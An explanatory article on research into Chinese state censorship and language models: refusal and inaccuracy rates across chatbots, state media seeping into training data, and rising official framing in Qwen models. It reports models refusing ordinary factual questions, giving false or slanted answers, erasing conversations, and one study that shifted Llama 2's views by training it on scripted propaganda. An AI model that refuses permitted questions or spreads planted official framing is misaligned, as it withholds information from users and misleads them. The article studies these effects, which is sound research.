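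The team tested this in 2022 with an online survey of 1,065 people in China, mostly from cities. Everyone read criticism of the government by an unnamed public figure. A control group read nothing about punishment. The others read that the critic had gone to prison for three years for one of three crimes, chosen at random: spreading harmful information, tax evasion, or soliciting prostitutes and group sex.

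All three charges reduced support for the critic, but the two non-political ones reduced it more. They also made respondents more likely to call the arrest reasonable and less willing to express solidarity online. Respondents also rated the critic as less moral, which fits the proposed explanation. The team reports that 89% believed the critic was guilty, but this counts everyone who chose 5, the midpoint, or higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

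The charges had less effect on self-censorship, which the team measured by whether people rejected criticism of the government in later questions. None of the charges increased it in the full sample. The prostitution charge increased it among respondents who said they criticised policies online and held looser moral standards, but the tax charge had no clear effect even in that group of 307. The team calls these findings suggestive.

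To see whether real arrests followed the same pattern, Pan and colleagues collected 13.7 million Weibo posts mentioning 28 critics arrested before or during a 2013 crackdown. Eleven faced non-political charges and 17 political ones. The team trained a language model on 48,126 labelled examples to classify posts as for or against the critic.

| Charge | For the critic, before → after arrest | Against the critic, before → after arrest |
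|---|---|---|
| Non-political | 40% → 28% | 16% → 51% |
| Political | 42% → 58% | 21% → 19% |

Calls for a critic's release also made up a larger share of posts about critics facing political charges than of posts about those facing non-political ones. Censors try to stop this kind of mobilisation, and a non-political charge seems to make it weaker to begin with.

The real charges were not assigned at random, however. Critics with larger followings were more likely to face non-political charges, and their audiences may have reacted differently to any arrest. The data also miss posts that censors deleted before the daily collection. The line between political and non-political charges is also less clear than in the survey. Two of the 11 "non-political" arrests were for profiting from spreading rumours, one was for libel and one for false accusation. All four concern what people said, and the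 rumour charges closely resemble "spreading harmful information", which the survey used as its example of a political crime.

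## From censored social media to language models

Pan used AI as a research tool before she studied it. The 2013 and 2014 studies had shown that Chinese censors target posts about protest, but not how many protests there were. Researchers usually count protests from newspaper reports, which works badly where the state controls the press. In *CASM* (2019), short for "collective action from social media", Han Zhang and Pan searched Chinese social media posts instead. They combined two deep-learning networks, one for images and one for text, to identify posts about protests and other offline collective action. The system found more than 100,000 events from 2010 to 2017.

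Zhang and Pan found that censorship did not substantially limit the number of events CASM detected. If censors delete 80% of posts about protests and ten people post about the same one, the chance that all ten posts disappear is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which helps explain the finding. The chance is higher when censors try to delete every post about an event. Compared with other datasets, CASM had a larger share of rural land disputes and a smaller share of ethnic and religious conflicts.

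Zhang and Pan decided what their networks should detect. A chatbot's developer makes similar decisions for millions of users, who can't see those decisions, and in China the government influences the result.

### Pre-training, post-training and China's rules

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a mass of text, much of it from the web, by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. For a text made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise

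log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Nothing in this sum rewards truth. If a slogan appears on thousands of pages, the model becomes good at completing it. If censors have removed an event from the web, the model has little from which to learn about it.

In post-training, the developer adjusts how the model answers. People write examples of good answers, and people or other models rate the model's own answers. Further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. At this stage a model can learn to be polite, to refuse to help with a crime, or to avoid a political question. A company that runs a chatbot can also add a separate filter that blocks certain questions or answers without changing the model.

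China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that the measures extend delegated enforcement from social media to AI. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must ensure their training data are lawful, screen out illegal content, and retrain models that produce it. Services with "the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this registration.

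The agency then checks how companies comply. It ran a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025, and reported in June that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. A gap in a Chinese model's training data can therefore result from its developer's efforts to obey the rules or from two decades of web page deletions.

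### 145 questions for nine models

Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in June 2023, each beginning "Please tell me about…". According to the labels in their supplement, 14 concern events from Pan's studies with King and Roberts, 57 come from Human Rights Watch reports on China, and 74 come from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. The subjects include the 2011 Fuzhou bombings and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

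Four of the nine models were China models: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The non-China models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2025. For most models, Pan and Xu ran 100 conversations, each containing all the questions in random order, but they could not obtain that many from Ernie Bot. Repetition matters because a model's output is partly random, so it may answer a question once and refuse it the next time.

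They measured the refusal rate, the length of each reply and whether it was "completely inaccurate". A reply counted as a refusal if it was empty, or if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This rule agreed with human and AI evaluations more than 90% of the time. A reply was completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The accuracy scores agreed with human judgments 83% of the time.

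The question about Liu Xiaobo shows why looking at refusals alone is not enough. Although the question identified Liu as a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one China model replied that he was a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Liu was a Chinese dissident whom the government imprisoned, so the reply is completely inaccurate, even though it is not a refusal and could be of normal length. Someone who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

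Other inaccurate replies were less bizarre. One model's answer about Wei Jingsheng included the objection that no official information identified him as a democracy activist. A reply about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law".

The figures below are for questions in Chinese. The last column is the completely inaccurate share divided by the share of questions the model did not refuse. This calculation is correct only if refusals are included in the total but not counted as inaccurate.

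| Model | Refusal rate | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 23% | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6% | 6% |

Pan and Xu left Llama 2 out of the accuracy test because it sometimes answered Chinese questions in English. Its two versions refused 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions, and no other model from outside China refused more.

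The results for accuracy are less uniform. According to the supplement's text, China models were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, but the regression table shows this only for Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. BaiChuan and ChatGLM differ from GPT-3.5 by 2.2 and 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4, and GPT-4 had a higher rate of inaccuracy than either. ChatGLM does look like the American models on this measure, but BaiChuan's low rate is misleading because the model refused so often that it had few chances to be wrong. About a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

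Length is the weakest of the three measures. Models from China gave shorter answers on average even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals, but much of that gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. Answers from ChatGLM, one of the models from China, averaged 447 characters, more than GPT-4's 382 to 390.

### Filters or missing data

A high refusal rate in Chinese models does not by itself show that the government caused it. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules that apply to it, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences. Pan and Xu made two comparisons to narrow down the possible causes.

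Pan and Xu first tested whether Chinese-language training data caused the refusals. If it did, the same questions in English should get many more answers. They tried this with every model except Ernie Bot. Refusals were generally more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between China and non-China models. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese text fully explains the refusals, but it is not decisive, because what a model learns in one language partly carries over to others.

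The Chinese and English questions also differ in tone. One question uses "Great Chinese Famine" in English but "three years of difficulty", the milder official name, in Chinese. Another refers to the 50 Cent Party in English but to "internet commentators" in Chinese. The blunter English wording could have caused more refusals in English and made the language gap look smaller than it is. Pan and Xu did not test the effect of wording, but they note that calling Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist might change a model's answer.

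For the other comparison, they used their judgment to pick out 30 less-sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the law against domestic violence. They then searched for these on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to check that information was available. The gap between China and non-China models was much smaller on these questions. Weaker technology or different customers should have produced a gap on every topic, so the result is good evidence that neither is the main cause.

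However, the Baidu check can't separate company filtering from gaps in training data. If Baidu returns plenty of pages on a topic, a Chinese developer could have trained on many such pages too. If censors have cleared a topic from the web, the model may know little about it even without a filter. Either cause would produce few refusals on the 30 questions and many on the other 115. The refusal measure makes the two harder to tell apart, since it counts even a short, truthful "I do not know" as a refusal.

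Better evidence would come from a topic that Chinese websites discuss freely but a model still avoids. In one example from Pan and Xu, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall popular with tourists. The model probably didn't lack information about the site, and they suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have triggered the refusal. In their manual tests, some questions also made Ernie Bot close the conversation and erase it from the user's history, which a lack of information would not explain. These cases point to deliberate filtering, but Pan and Xu did not measure how common they are.

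Another clue is that the version of ChatGLM Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later China models. But that is only one model, and they point out that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

Pan and Xu describe the study as observational and do not claim to have shown that regulation causes the refusals. They compared four China models, whose refusal rates vary from 10% to 60%, with non-China models from only two American companies. They also sent the questions through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, so the results may differ from what people see in a chatbot. Reporters Without Borders, in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, asked three Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, and none gave any information. The models in the study are now old, and Pan and Xu advise other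 researchers to update the questions as well.

### State media in American models

The comparison uses non-China models as a baseline, but Chinese state media have influenced some of those too. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Roberts, Pan's co-author on the censorship studies, was part of the team.

They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train models, for long overlaps with two kinds of Chinese state media: newspaper articles that followed a government script, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's ideas. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the Chinese-language collection. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government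 or news sites, so excluding those sites would not remove most of the material.

Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the team tested what the models had memorised. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed distinctive state media phrases between 3% and almost 10% of the time when given the first ten words.

The team then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and further pre-trained copies of it on different Chinese texts. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media and ordinary web text had a similar but weaker effect. When the team asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After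 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer was that China is a democracy.

The team could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. Some of this difference could come from text written by Chinese speakers who are simply fond of their country. The experiment with Llama 2 makes state media a likely contributor, but Waight and colleagues can't say how closely that experiment resembles the way commercial models are trained. They repeated the memorisation and language tests on the newest models available when the paper came out, with similar results.

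These findings make the contrast in Pan and Xu's study less clear. GPT-3.5 refused none of their questions in Chinese, yet its answers to questions in Chinese tended to favour the Chinese government. A model can answer every question and still repeat material that a government planted for other readers.

American models also refuse some political requests without orders from Beijing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'…*, reported a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten commercial models, most of them American. On average, they refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% concerning five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. These results show that a refusal does not prove government compulsion. They do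 not explain the gap that Pan and Xu found, however, because writing a flyer is a different task from answering a factual question.

### Fewer refusals, more official answers

Newer Chinese models may refuse less often and repeat the government's account more often. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that take images as well as text, seven of them Chinese. They collected 21,708 replies and used another AI model to judge whether each one refused and whether it promoted the government's account. One reply described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military parade".

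Across four generations of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, the share of replies with official framing rose while refusals became less common overall:

| Model | Official framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

The newer models were also larger and wrote about four times as much, which gave them more chances to use an official phrase. The judge identified only 44% of the replies that a majority of human experts considered official framing, so the true rates are probably higher. The experts often disagreed about which replies counted.

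Yang and colleagues adapted Pan and Xu's comparison of more and less sensitive topics. Official framing appeared in 18.4% of Chinese models' replies about sensitive images and 5.9% of those from other models, compared with 3.5% and 0.4% for less sensitive images. The gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to 3, but with a second AI judge the change was smaller and not statistically significant. The Chinese training data could again differ between the two sets of topics.

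The team's search for refusal phrases, such as apologies, found only 4.6% of the replies with official framing. Pan and Xu's accuracy measure would detect an answer that described a column of tanks as a parade, but not one that gave the main facts and then adopted the government's view of them.

Other recent tests also found that Chinese models often repeated official positions or left information out. On a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17 to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and an AI judge classed 98 of its answers to 113 sensitive questions (87%) as censored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight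 Qwen models* (2026). This figure is not comparable with DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate because it covers more than refusals. Interpretic AI did not name the judge, and it has an interest in the result because it publishes modified versions of Qwen.

These models have many users outside China. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that people had downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. It also reported that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. A business that builds a product on such a model may pass the omission on to customers without noticing.

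### Biased answers and the limits of neutrality

None of these tests measured how biased answers affect the people who read them. Pan co-wrote a paper that did, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), though it was about American politics. Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited about 300 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to a chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no added bias. Participants talked freely with the chatbot during two tasks, giving their opinions on little-known political topics and playing a mayor who had to divide money between public services.

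People who used a biased chatbot moved towards its position in both tasks, even when the bias ran against their own party. Those who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but the relationship was weak. The experiment measured opinions and choices straight after a conversation, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. People's views should also be easiest to change on little-known topics. A Chinese user who asks about an unfamiliar dissident is in a similar position, but nobody in the experiment received a refusal or a censored answer.

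In *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible–But Here is How to Approximate it* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues, again including Pan, argue that chatbots cannot be made completely neutral, because people disagree about what counts as neutral and developers' choices of data and methods already favour some views. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to single answers, such as presenting several reasonable views or stating that an answer has a slant. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating comparable political requests alike. The last is to have a range of models with different outlooks, so that no single one dominates.

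Refusing to answer is also on the list. It keeps a model from taking sides but leaves the user without information, and Pan and Xu count the same behaviour as a sign of censorship. The difference is in which questions a model refuses and who required it to. A model withholds an opinion when it declines to recommend a candidate in any election, but it withholds a fact when it won't say who Liu Xiaobo was, and the user may not be able to tell which rule led to the refusal.
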